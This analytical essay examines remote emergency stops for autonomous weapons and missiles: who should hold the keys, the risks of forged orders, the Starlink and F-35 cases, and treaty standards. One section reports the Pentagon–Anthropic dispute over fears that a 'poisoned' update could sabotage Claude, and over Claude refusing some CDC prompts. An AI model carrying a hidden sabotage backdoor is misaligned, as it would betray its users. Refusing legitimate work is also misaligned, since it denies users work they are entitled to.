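The control centre applies the same rule to 010011 and 110110 and gets back 011010. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the code, provided nobody uses the key twice. But someone first has to deliver the key securely to both ends.

Disarming the warhead would be the cheapest way to stop the missile, but the other side might not believe it had worked and might retaliate. Frankel therefore wanted other countries to be able to see that the missile had been stopped. A conventional explosion would show up on radar, but a country could fake one and leave the warhead intact. He also considered a very small nuclear explosion far above the earth, which other countries could detect by its X-rays. A cruise missile could turn towards an uninhabited area and climb to where others could observe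 it.

The best-known objection, which predates Frankel's paper, came from the US Strategic Air Command. It refused to put destruct systems on operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets might find a way to blow them all up in flight. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser's account of this refusal. General Thomas Power, who once led the command, also warned that a self-destruct mechanism would let insiders with the right knowledge "dud" the weapon.

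Frankel took both dangers seriously and suggested splitting each code and storing the pieces at separate sites, so that no single site held it all. Any *n* of the *m* pieces could be enough to reconstruct a code, which would keep it available if some sites were lost. He also proposed a "disable code" that would permanently switch off a missile's destruct receiver once leaders had irrevocably decided on war, so that even a stolen destruct code would then be useless.

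The disable code is a good answer to the fear of losing a whole arsenal, but it creates a smaller risk that people who launched a missile without permission would use the code to prevent anyone from stopping it. Frankel therefore wanted to keep these codes high in the chain of command.

Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they were uncomfortable with a destruct system, mainly because it would make missiles more complicated and less reliable. Others might argue that a president who could call missiles back would be tempted to "play chicken" by launching them. Frankel considered this unrealistic, given the previous 40 years. But he also thought the extra 20 minutes would make a threat to launch on warning of an attack more credible, which some people would see as a danger.

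His disable code suits nuclear missiles much better than autonomous weapons. A stop on a nuclear missile is mainly meant to prevent an accidental war, so little is lost by disabling the stop once leaders have chosen war. Armies use loitering munitions throughout a war, and that is when their crews most need to call off mistaken attacks.

### Is a remote stop worth the risk?

The argument that a remote stop does more harm than good has four premises:

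1. A remote stop needs a receiver that acts on signals from outside the weapon.
2. The enemy can send signals to that receiver.
3. Sooner or later, the enemy will send a false stop order that the weapon accepts.
4. The damage from false stops will be greater than the harm that real ones prevent.

If all four are true, an army should leave the remote stop out.

A remote stop needs a receiver, but the enemy may not have access to it. A drone on a fibre-optic cable receives its orders through the cable, and an air-defence crew beside its battery can use a switch on a buried wire. A false stop could be disastrous for the battery, so a wired switch is probably the better choice there.

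For weapons that need radio, the third premise is false if the enemy has to guess a 64-bit code, but much more plausible if he can capture weapons. If 500 drones share one key and each has a 1% chance of being captured, the key will almost certainly be lost. If each drone has its own key, the enemy has to steal the master key or find a fault in the software.

The choice of keys can decide whether the fourth premise holds. Suppose that 10 of 500 munitions are about to attack something they shouldn't and that the crews can stop half of them. If one mistaken attack does as much harm as 19 sound attacks do good, as in the earlier example, the five stops are worth 5 × 19 = 95 sound attacks. A false order to the whole fleet would cancel the other 490 attacks. The remote stop is therefore worth having if the chance of such an order is below

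95 ÷ 490 ≈ 19%.

A shared key fails this test by a wide margin if the enemy is 99% likely to capture it and then uses it in time. Separate keys pass easily if the chance of losing the master key is 1%. These numbers are invented. A commander who expected fewer mistakes or cared less about them would get a lower limit.

A stolen key is less useful if it expires. If the crew creates a new key for each one-hour flight, the enemy has to capture a munition, extract the key and use it within the hour. If each munition also has its own key, even a key extracted in time would not stop any other munition. An uncrewed boat on a month's patrol is harder to protect, because it needs either a key that lasts a month or new keys sent by radio, which the boat would also have to authenticate.

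The receiver can also limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. If it accepts only orders that disarm the weapon or suspend its attacks, the thief can't use the key to choose a new target. The US Air Force similarly requires safeguards in its nuclear software that make a launch far easier to inhibit than to enable, according to the Arms Control Association. An army could accept a stop order from one person but require two people to lift it.

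An order that makes the weapon safer does not always make people safer, as with the interceptor and the drone over a town. Temporary suspension limits the damage from a false order because the crew can resume the attack once they discover the order was false. For a ship defending itself against missiles, that may be too late.

An enemy has little need to steal an authentication key if jamming alone makes the munition stop. A false stop order is more valuable to him against a weapon that keeps attacking when jammed. If such a weapon had no receiver before, adding one also creates a risk that a software fault will let a message reach the guidance system, which is another reason to put the stop on a separate circuit.

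## Who should hold the switch

Authentication ensures that only someone with the key can stop a weapon, but somebody has to decide who gets a key. The weapon's crew is the obvious choice. Keys could also go to their commander, their government, the company that made the weapon, the state that sold it, an ally, an international body or even the enemy, and several of them could hold keys at once.

### Eight possible holders

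| Holder | What it can see | How fast it can act | Whom it answers to | How it could abuse the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | One weapon's video and status, if the link works | Seconds | The field commander | Cancel lawful attacks he dislikes |
| Field commander | Reports from several units | Seconds to minutes | Headquarters and military courts | Overrule an operator's doubts to get a result |
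| National government | Ceasefire talks and intelligence, but rarely a single target | Minutes to hours | Voters, or nobody | Halt a unit's defence for political gain |
| Manufacturer or service provider | Software faults and network traffic | Seconds on its own network, otherwise perhaps never | Owners, customers and regulators | Cut off a customer during a dispute |
| Supplier state | Its own intelligence about the buyer's war | Hours to days | Its own voters | Force the buyer to change policy |
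| Ally | Its own troops and aircraft nearby | Seconds, if the forces are linked | Its own government | Veto operations it dislikes |
| International body | What governments and satellites report | Hours to weeks | Its member states | Favour the side its powerful members support |
| Adversary | What stands at the target, often better than anyone | Seconds | Its own government | Stop every attack |

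People close to the weapon can judge a single target, while people further away know more about the war. An operator may see that a munition is diving at a weather radar without knowing that the government has just agreed a ceasefire, and the government can't watch every munition. It therefore makes sense for the operator to be able to stop one weapon, the field commander every weapon in his area, and the government all of them.

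All three key holders belong to the side that launched the attack, so their keys don't protect civilians whom that side intends to hit, as the strike on the Zaporizhzhia gas station suggests. This is the main reason to consider outside holders.

An ally's aircrew may know within seconds that a friendly missile is coming at them. When the USS Gettysburg fired at US Navy jets, a stop button in the jets' cockpits might have been quicker than waiting for the ship's crew to order a ceasefire. But a frightened pilot could stop missiles that were chasing an enemy aircraft nearby, and an enemy who recovered a crashed jet might extract the key that authorizes the stop command.

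The adversary is often best placed to know that a target is civilian, because the target is in one of its own towns. But it also has a strong incentive to stop lawful attacks. Limiting it to three stops a month, for example, wouldn't solve this, since it would use them on the attacks that most threatened its army, whether or not they were lawful. Giving it the right to request a stop, perhaps by hotline, would be safer than giving it the power to order one.

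### A private may stop what only a colonel may launch

Armies restrict who may order an attack because a mistaken one kills people and nobody can reverse it. A mistaken pause usually wastes only some time, so an army can let a private suspend an attack that only a colonel could have ordered, much as shooting ranges commonly let anyone present call a ceasefire.

Lifting the suspension, unlike imposing it, should require the same authority as the original launch because it restarts the attack. Otherwise the private could in effect order an attack by pressing the button twice. If the colonel can lift the suspension immediately, the private's stop only makes him reconsider the attack. That still has some value, particularly if the system records who lifted the suspension and what the private had reported.

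The reasoning fails for weapons that are protecting people. If pausing a ship's air defences could let an attack sink it, the captain has good reason to control the stop as tightly as the order to fire. The same applies to a stop that destroys the weapon.

### One of three or two of three

If several people have stop buttons, a designer can let any one of them stop the weapon or require a set number to agree. Suppose an operator, a commander and a legal adviser each have a button. Each fails to press it 20% of the time when an attack should be stopped, and presses it by mistake 5% of the time when an attack is sound. Assume for now that their errors are independent.

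If any one of them can stop the weapon, a needed stop is missed only when all three fail:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

But a sound attack survives only if none of the three presses by mistake, so mistaken stops occur in

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

of sound attacks. If two must agree, a needed stop is missed when at least two fail:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

A mistaken stop now takes at least two mistaken presses:

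3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

The last two columns apply these rates to 1,000 attacks, of which 20 should be stopped.

| Rule | Needed stops missed | Sound attacks stopped | Bad attacks that go ahead | Sound attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder only | 20% | 5% | 4 | 49 |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 14.3% | 0.2 | 140 |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% | 2.1 | 7 |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.01% | 9.8 | 0.1 |

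Requiring all three holders to agree is a poor rule for an emergency stop because it misses nearly half of the stops that are needed. The choice between letting any one holder stop an attack and requiring two of the three depends on how much harm a missed stop does compared with a mistaken one. If one bad attack does as much harm as 19 sound attacks do good, errors over 1,000 attacks are equivalent to losing about 143 sound attacks under the any-one rule and about 47 under the two-of-three rule. Near a town, where perhaps 100 of the 1,000 attacks should be stopped, the any-one rule is better, with a loss of about 144 compared with 204.

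The any-one rule is also better if a stop only pauses the attack briefly. If pausing a sound attack does a tenth as much harm as losing it, the total harm in the original case is about 17 under the any-one rule and about 40 under the two-of-three rule. An army could therefore let any one holder suspend an attack but require two to destroy the weapon.

Requiring a second person to press the switch delays the stop. If the three holders press after 4, 8 and 15 seconds, the any-one rule stops the weapon after 4 seconds and the two-of-three rule after 8. The munition's dive at the weather radar lasts 7.5 seconds, so the two-of-three rule stops it too late.

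Extra holders help much less if they share the same bad information, as operators at three posts did in US Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shot down in 2003. If all three holders always make the same mistakes, every rule has the error rates of a single holder. People may also leave the decision to each other. If sharing responsibility made each holder fail to press 60% of the time, the any-one rule would miss 0.6³ = 21.6% of needed stops, slightly more than a single attentive operator would miss.

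### Starlink off Crimea and at the front

Ukraine's armed forces use SpaceX's Starlink network to direct drones. In 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, but the drones lost their connection before they arrived. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast.

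Musk replied publicly that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because this would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his own account. The correction matters for judging Musk, since declining to extend a service is different from cutting it off during an attack, but the result for the boats was the same. In either case, a private citizen had decided whether a government's weapons could reach their target, and no voter or commander could overrule him.

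In early 2026 SpaceX restricted Starlink again, this time at Ukraine's request. Starlink has never been officially sold in Russia, but reports from 2024 onward described Russian troops using terminals imported through third countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). By the end of 2025, the troops were fitting the terminals to attack drones. Ukrainian News (2026) reported that the terminals let crews control one type, the BM-35, in real time, with a range of up to 500 kilometres.

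SpaceX first restricted Starlink as an emergency measure. Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, calling the restrictions temporary. They apparently limited use at high speed, which could have affected Ukrainian drones too. Ukraine then drew up a whitelist of approved terminals, and SpaceX was to disconnect the rest. Civilians could register at a government service centre and soldiers through a secure military system, as Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces* explains.

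DroneXL (2026) reported that the whitelist took effect on 5 February, cutting off Russian forces along the entire front and causing their command to collapse in several sectors. The claims about its effect come largely from Beskrestnov, who had an interest in presenting the whitelist as a success.

This arrangement divided the power to disconnect terminals between Ukraine, which decided which ones to allow, and SpaceX, which carried out the decision. Neither could easily have done this alone. The whitelist also made disconnection the default, so a Ukrainian unit that forgot to register could lose its link.

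Cutting off a drone's terminal disconnects its pilot, but a drone that can select targets by itself may carry on. Russian crews also had other ways to connect, such as mobile-phone modems with stolen SIM cards (Euromaidan Press, *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, 2026).

### The F-35 and its supply chain

In March 2025, European newspapers asked whether the United States could remotely disable F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. The rumour was old, but it returned after Washington abruptly cut military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* collected the official replies:

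- Belgium's chief of defence said on 5 March that he had "no indication that this is possible".
- The Swiss defence department said on 7 March that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics from outside, and that Switzerland needed no consent to use its weapons in its own defence.
- The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, pointed to both statements on 8 March.

The Pentagon's F-35 office followed on 18 March with "There is no kill switch", which Lockheed Martin republished on its website.

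TWZ found no evidence of a switch either. The denials alone don't prove much, because the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin want to sell aircraft, and Belgium and Switzerland had already chosen them. Outsiders can't inspect the software. But a hidden switch would put the seller at risk, since an enemy might find it, and future sales could collapse if it became known.

TWZ's main argument was that the United States doesn't need a switch. Most foreign F-35s depend on American support in at least three ways:

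- Many electronic components are sealed, and buyers have to send them to designated facilities for repair.
- A US-controlled computer network, ALIS, and its successor, ODIN, manage maintenance and load data before each flight.
- That data includes files on enemy air defences, which the jets use to choose routes that avoid detection. Foreign buyers pay for the work but may not run independent tests outside the United States.

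Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the jets, and the United States refused definitively in 2009, according to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman. Israel, the exception, negotiated the right to operate its jets outside the US network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad.

A government that lost this support could keep some jets flying for a while with spares and parts from other aircraft. These jets would be less capable and more vulnerable, but the loss of support would not bring down a jet already on its way to a target. The threat of exclusion is real. The United States and its partners expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 after it bought Russian air-defence missiles, and Turkey never received jets it had already paid for.

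Cutting off support could also hurt the supplier, because the dependence isn't entirely one-way. BAE Systems, a British company, works on American programmes and earned 42% of its revenue in the United States in 2023. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute in London argued that a country relying on the United States for targeting, long-range communications and munitions has bigger worries than the F-35's data files. This is a fair point about Europe's general position, but it does little to reassure a country buying F-35s.

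### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute over supplier control reached US courts in 2026. Anthropic, an AI company, supplied its language model Claude to the Pentagon under terms that barred using it for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and in late February and early March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which excluded it from defence contracts.

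Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment, warning that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. In a declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A second declaration one week later omitted this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces this change.

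Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, testified that the company can't "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. The model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks it. Updating it means replacing the whole model after the Pentagon and cloud providers have tested the new one. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch".

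This evidence came from an Anthropic executive with an interest in the result, but the government didn't rebut it. At a hearing in March, its lawyer conceded that he had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without consent, although he said an audit was under way, according to S&P Global. The government later told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It now feared that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" update.

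A buyer can defend against a bad update by testing it or keeping the old version, but tests might miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions, and the old version may have flaws that the new one fixes. The California court noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so this problem would arise with other AI suppliers too.

Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in operations. He later said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, its leaders had told the Pentagon to expect to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's red lines. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policies. If Michael's account is right, such a call would differ from an emergency stop because the operation couldn't begin until the company answered. That would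 give a supplier a share in the authority to fire, which is much harder to justify than a power to pause.

The courts reached different results under different laws. In August, the California court ruled that the designation before it was illegal retaliation and that the government had no articulable basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation 2–1. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges said a supplier's good intentions didn't matter under that law.

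The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

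The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. The Starlink cases support this, but they are weaker evidence against a supplier whose software runs on the customer's own machines.

### An off switch and other kinds of dependence

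The three disputes involve several different powers, and only some of them could stop a weapon in flight.

| What the supplier controls | How soon the weapon is affected | Could it end an attack under way? |
|---|---|---|
| A remote off switch | Seconds | Yes |
| The network that carries the command link | Seconds | Only if the weapon needs a pilot or stops when it loses contact |
| Refusals built into the software | When the forbidden task comes up | Perhaps, if the software checks each attack |
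| Updates | At the next update | No |
| Target and mission data | From the next mission onwards | No |
| Spare parts and repairs | Probably weeks or months | No |

A supplier's power over its product can depend on where the product runs, as with Anthropic's Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful use in real time. The government version only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The refusals came from limits built in beforehand, not from anyone switching the model off, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

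The maker of an autonomous munition that carries all its software on board would have little power over it after delivery. Such munitions need far less support than a fighter, so a buyer with 10,000 of them in a warehouse could launch them for some time without spare parts, although their target data would gradually go out of date. If the munition had to consult a model in a company's data centre before each attack, the company could stop it by withdrawing the service, provided that the munition did not attack without it.

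Withholding parts and data is a slow and imprecise way for a supplier to prevent misuse. It weakens the buyer's whole force, including the weapons it uses lawfully, and doesn't stop an imminent attack. A remote switch could be more precise, but that precision also gives the buyer more reason to fear it.

### Zittrain's switch for captured weapons

In 2014 the Islamic State group captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with US-made equipment from three army divisions. In Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed fitting such weapons with a timed expiry. A tank or missile would stop working after a set date unless it received a coded renewal from a satellite. The satellite would send renewals routinely until somebody reported the weapon stolen.

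Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014 and used the weapons it seized there to take the Mosul Dam about eight weeks later. If the captured vehicles had needed renewed authorization every 30 days, all of them would have stopped working by then, unless someone had bypassed the lock. A weapon captured at a random point in the 30-day period would stay usable for another 15 days on average. Such a switch acts too slowly to stop a munition diving at a radar, but it could stop an enemy from building an arsenal out of captured drones.

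An enemy would have to jam the renewals for weeks, but communications are still a weakness. Phone locks rely on mobile-phone towers, which battlefields lack. When Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* asked Zittrain what infrastructure the switch would need, he suggested that the technology used to direct remotely piloted drones might work.

Zittrain considered three possible holders. The simplest was the original recipient, so that Iraq, for example, could disable tanks stolen from it. The second was the supplying government, which would turn weapons from a product into a service. The third was the UN Security Council, though he expected members such as China and Russia to veto most attempts to use the switch. He thought this arrangement could still work against a group that nearly every government opposed.

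He acknowledged that many buyers "would no doubt turn elsewhere" if the supplier held the switch. Their concern is reasonable. If a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that its supplier will disable its 1,000 drones in a war, it will probably lose either none or all of them, so it can't plan for a loss of about 100. It would lose them when the supplier disagreed with it about the war. The buyer could split the order between two suppliers, but it would then need two sets of parts and training.

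How far buyers would act on this concern depends on their alternatives. In March 2025 Canada was reviewing its F-35 contract, and Portugal's defence minister had raised similar doubts. Gizmodo noted that neither government mentioned a kill switch. Lockheed Martin still expected around 600 F-35s to be based in Europe by 2035. European governments accept heavy dependence on the F-35 because it has no close substitute. Many companies make small drones, so a buyer who objected to a foreign switch could easily find a drone without one.

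A switch held only by the recipient avoids most of this problem. But it doesn't restrain the recipient, and a government that loses its capital may also lose its keys. Zittrain also worried that suppliers might send more weapons abroad because they trusted the switch. If people then learned to bypass it, the result would be worse than having no switch.

### Two armies and one international key holder

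An international body that held the switch would have to judge between conflicting requests from countries at war, though it might seem the fairest holder because it belongs to neither side. Suppose it can deactivate the autonomous weapons of both countries. Country A asks it to stop B's munitions, which A says are heading for a hospital. Country B replies that they are heading for a command post next door, and asks the body to stop the drones that A is using to attack B's troops.

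The body could grant both requests, but that would help whichever side depends less on autonomous weapons. If B has ten times as much ordinary artillery, stopping the drones on both sides could decide the war in B's favour. If A's drones include the interceptors that protect its cities, the stop could also expose A's civilians to attack. Refusing both requests would avoid taking sides but make the key useless.

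Judging each request on its merits would be better if the body could do it. It would need independent pictures of the hospital and the command post within minutes, and both governments would have an incentive to lie. They would lose nothing by asking, so they might send 100 requests of which only 5 were justified. If the body judged each one correctly 90% of the time, it would on average grant 4.5 justified requests and 9.5 unjustified ones, so about two-thirds of its stops would be mistakes.

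The body could discourage false claims by penalising them, for example by suspending a country's right to request deactivation. But patients in that country would then be unprotected the next time a hospital really was in danger, even though the false claims were their government's.

If the UN Security Council controlled the switch, any of its five permanent members could veto the deactivation of its own weapons or an ally's. A panel of technicians would be quicker and perhaps more neutral, but few governments would let unelected foreigners disarm them during a war. A spy on the panel might also give one side the power to disarm the other. Requiring several panel members to agree would reduce that danger but slow down every deactivation.

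A much narrower role could work. The two governments could let the body act only when both consent, for instance at the start of a ceasefire. It would then send a stop order to both arsenals at the same time, so neither side would have to stop first. The body wouldn't have to decide who was right. Each side would know in advance which weapons would stop and for how long, and interceptors could be exempt.

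This would help with an uncrewed boat that its own navy could no longer reach, if the body had a separate link to the boat. It would not help the hospital, because B would not consent to that stop.

Even this narrow role depends on both armies leaving the receivers connected. An army that regretted the agreement could cut one wire in each of its weapons, and the body might not find out until it sent the stop order and that army's weapons kept attacking.

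## Whether rival states could share a standard

An army that secretly disconnects a shared switch gains an advantage over one that leaves it connected. But a common standard doesn't have to include a shared switch. Rival states could agree on any of five things, from least to most demanding:

- a duty to give autonomous weapons an emergency stop;
- figures for how quickly and reliably the stop must work;
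- a procedure for asking another state to stop its weapons;
- a common signal format for stop orders;
- a stop that each side can operate on the other's weapons.

According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the feasibility of an arms control agreement depends on whether countries can clearly state the restraint they want, comply with it, and verify that others do, and on how many countries must take part. The five kinds of agreement differ greatly in these respects.

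| What states share | What each must reveal | What happens if a rival cheats | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to have a stop | That the stop exists | An honest state keeps the benefit of its own stop | A demonstration |
| Performance figures | Test results, perhaps including resistance to jamming | The rival saves weight and money, and more of its weapons go astray | Repeated trials on randomly chosen weapons |
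| A request procedure | That a weapon is its own, and roughly where it is | False requests waste time or spare a real target | Logs kept by both sides |
| A signal format | Message layout and perhaps frequencies | A weapon that signals "disarmed" may still be live | Listening to the signals and examining the weapon |
| A stop on each other's weapons | Working keys and how the receivers behave | One side's weapons stop and the other's don't | Reliably, only by using it |

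A requirement that autonomous weapons have an emergency stop is the easiest standard for rival states to accept, because it doesn't require them to reveal secrets. It is close to the deactivation clause in the Geneva draft, though the November 2026 conference left open whether any instrument would be binding. However, a state could meet the requirement with a stop that works poorly.

Performance figures would rule out bad stops, and states have already accepted failure limits for scattered landmines. The safest figures to share concern what a weapon does after it has received a valid order. A rule might require a munition to open its firing circuit within one second in at least 95% of trials. An enemy who can't produce a valid order learns almost nothing useful from that. To support the claim with 95% confidence, inspectors would need 59 successes in a row, since a munition that stopped exactly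 95% of the time would manage this with a chance of only

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%.

Figures on resistance to jamming are much more sensitive. If a government publishes the strongest jamming its stop orders can get through, the enemy learns how strong a jammer to build. If it publishes a rule that weapons halt after ten seconds without contact, the enemy also learns how long to keep jamming.

A request procedure leaves the decision with the weapon's owner. Suppose an uncrewed boat is 20 kilometres from a ferry route and moving towards it at 10 metres a second. It would arrive in about 33 minutes. If the request takes 5 minutes to reach the right officer, the owner takes 15 minutes to identify the boat and decide, and the order takes 5 minutes to send and carry out, the boat stops about 8 minutes before it would reach the route. The same procedure would be too slow for a boat 10 kilometres away or a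 munition in a 7.5-second dive.

The owner may hesitate to admit that the boat is its own, particularly if the boat was on a secret mission. The procedure could let a government reply that the danger is over without saying whose boat it was. False requests are a smaller problem than they would be for an international key holder, because the owner can refuse them.

A common signal format adds little if each army stops only its own weapons. Publishing the layout wouldn't help an enemy forge an order, but if the frequency were also common, the enemy would know which part of the spectrum to jam. A common format is more useful for signals that describe a weapon than for signals that command it. For example, an unmanned boat could use a standard light or radio message meaning "disarmed and adrift" to warn other ships without giving them control of the boat.

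Letting each side deactivate the other's weapons would be the fastest way to save a hospital that only one side knows about, but either side could also use this power to stop lawful attacks.

### Why a state might build a stop but refuse to halt under jamming

Suppose a reliable emergency stop is worth 2 points to the country that builds it, after subtracting the cost, because it saves friendly troops and prevents attacks the country would regret. It is also worth 1 point to the country's rival, because some of those attacks would have hit the rival's towns. If countries A and B both build a stop, each gets 3 points. If only A builds one, A gets 2 points. A gets 1 point if only B builds one, and 0 if neither does. A gains 2 points by building a stop whatever B does, so it has a reason to build one even without a treaty.

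A rule that weapons halt when jammed changes A's calculation, because B can then protect its targets with a jammer. In the table below, each country decides secretly whether its weapons halt or carry on when they lose contact. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B's weapons halt | B's weapons carry on |
|---|---|---|
| **A's weapons halt** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A's weapons carry on** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

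If both countries' weapons halt, neither has to fear weapons that nobody can stop, and jamming protects both equally. If only A's weapons halt, B can block A's attacks while its own continue. A therefore prefers to halt if B halts (3 points instead of 2) and to carry on if B carries on (1 instead of 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player wants to cooperate, but only if it can trust the other to do so.

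Let p be the chance that B's weapons really do halt. Halting gives A an average of 3p points, and carrying on gives it 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Halting is better when

3p > p + 1, or p > ½.

So A has to think it more likely than not that B is complying.

These payoffs are invented, and several conclusions depend on them. If A could lose the war by being the only one to halt, its payoff in that cell might be −4 instead of 0. A would then agree to halt only if p exceeded 5/6, or about 83%. Both countries would still prefer mutual restraint, but they would need much better evidence of each other's behaviour.

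If a country could win a decisive victory by carrying on while its rival halted, the payoff for doing so might be 4 instead of 2. A would then do better by carrying on regardless of what B did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and A wouldn't halt even if it were certain that B was complying. An agreement would need penalties that made cheating less attractive, such as A reprogramming its own weapons as soon as it caught B cheating.

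Whether an owner has a reason to build a stop without a treaty also depends on the payoffs. For a munition that otherwise needs no receiver, the risk of a forged order might reduce the stop's value to its owner from 2 to −1, and the owner would then leave it out. The payoffs could be different for air-defence batteries, boats and swarms, so a single rule for all of them would be harder to agree on.

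### What allies and robot makers already share

NATO members have agreed on a standard for drone control, STANAG 4586, which lets one country's control station work with another country's drone. The station sends standard messages, and a vehicle-specific module translates them into commands for that drone. The standard defines five levels of interoperability. At the lowest, an ally receives the drone's pictures indirectly. Higher levels add direct reception, then control of the camera or other payload, then control of the flight, and then launch and landing.

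The message set includes a standard order to terminate the flight, but the drone's maker decides whether that means cutting the engine, opening a parachute or something else. Having the standard also doesn't give an ally the secret keys to a particular drone.

The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS) grew out of a US military project on ground robots, and SAE International, an engineering standards body, now maintains it. It divides a robot into components, such as the arm and wheels of a bomb-disposal robot, that exchange standard messages. A "Set Emergency" message puts a component into an emergency state, and "Clear Emergency" lets it leave that state once the emergency conditions are over. The basic message carries the sender's address but no cryptographic proof of who sent it, so a weapon would need added authentication.

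Rival states could also share a standard for vocabulary. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a Brazilian working paper that suggested using a robotics standard from IEEE, an engineers' association, as a building block for confidence-building measures. The standard sets out concepts for "ethically driven" robots and the relations between them. A shared vocabulary could help diplomats avoid misunderstandings over words such as "deactivate", but it wouldn't make one country's weapon respond to another's order.

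These standards show that engineers know how to write common stop messages, but they are weak evidence that rivals would accept a common stop. Allies use the messages so that they can control one another's drones. A Norwegian unit may want a Danish station to take over its drone, and if the Danes send a wrong order, the two can resolve the problem afterwards. Rivals build their drones to prevent such takeovers. Anyone can buy the SAE standards, so secrecy about the format is not the obstacle.

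### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, partly because it had stationed nuclear weapons in allied countries where its control over them was weak. Unlike an emergency stop, a PAL works only before launch, but it is still a useful precedent because American officials had to decide whether to help rival states control their own weapons.

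In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described the locks on American nuclear weapons at a conference in Michigan, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans, so better Soviet locks were in the American interest. This benefit corresponds to the 1 point that a country gains from its rival's stop in the earlier example.

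China asked for help with permissive action links (PALs) in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused because it feared that helping would reveal too much about how American warheads worked.

In *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007), David Sanger and William Broad of The New York Times reported that Washington had helped Pakistan with nuclear security after the attacks of September 2001 but had decided against sharing the locks. Pakistani officials were also cautious, because they suspected that any American technology in their warheads might contain a hidden kill switch. Rivals would probably be just as suspicious of an offer to supply ready-made stop circuits for their drones, however well the circuits worked.

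In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares cases of American nuclear assistance. He argues that whether a state can share a technology depends on the technology itself as well as on politics. An official can explain a simple idea in a speech, but passing on a complex system takes long contact between engineers, which exposes more secrets and requires more trust.

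If Ding is right, states could share some parts of an emergency stop much more easily than others. The advice to keep the stop circuit separate from the targeting software fits in one sentence, and the Pentagon has already published it. But showing a rival how to fit such a circuit to the rival's munition could require both sides to discuss the fuze, the radio and how the weapon fails.

In all these cases, each government would have kept its own codes, so sharing a lock's design would not have let a rival open or close it. The cases therefore suggest that rivals could exchange safety ideas, and perhaps accept a common duty to use them, but they offer little evidence about whether a state would let a rival stop its weapons.

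### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were regularly harassing each other, and some had collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to make such encounters less dangerous. It required ships to keep clear of each other's formations, use recognised signals when manoeuvring close together, and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at each other. It also required aircraft crews to approach ships with caution. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them.

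The agreement succeeded partly because it required little trust. It didn't limit the number or design of ships, so neither side had to reveal secrets to inspectors. If a Soviet destroyer cut across an American carrier's bow, the carrier's crew saw it happen. Both navies also risked losing valuable ships and sailors. A request procedure for autonomous weapons would share some of these features, since each government would know which requests it had sent and how its rival had answered.

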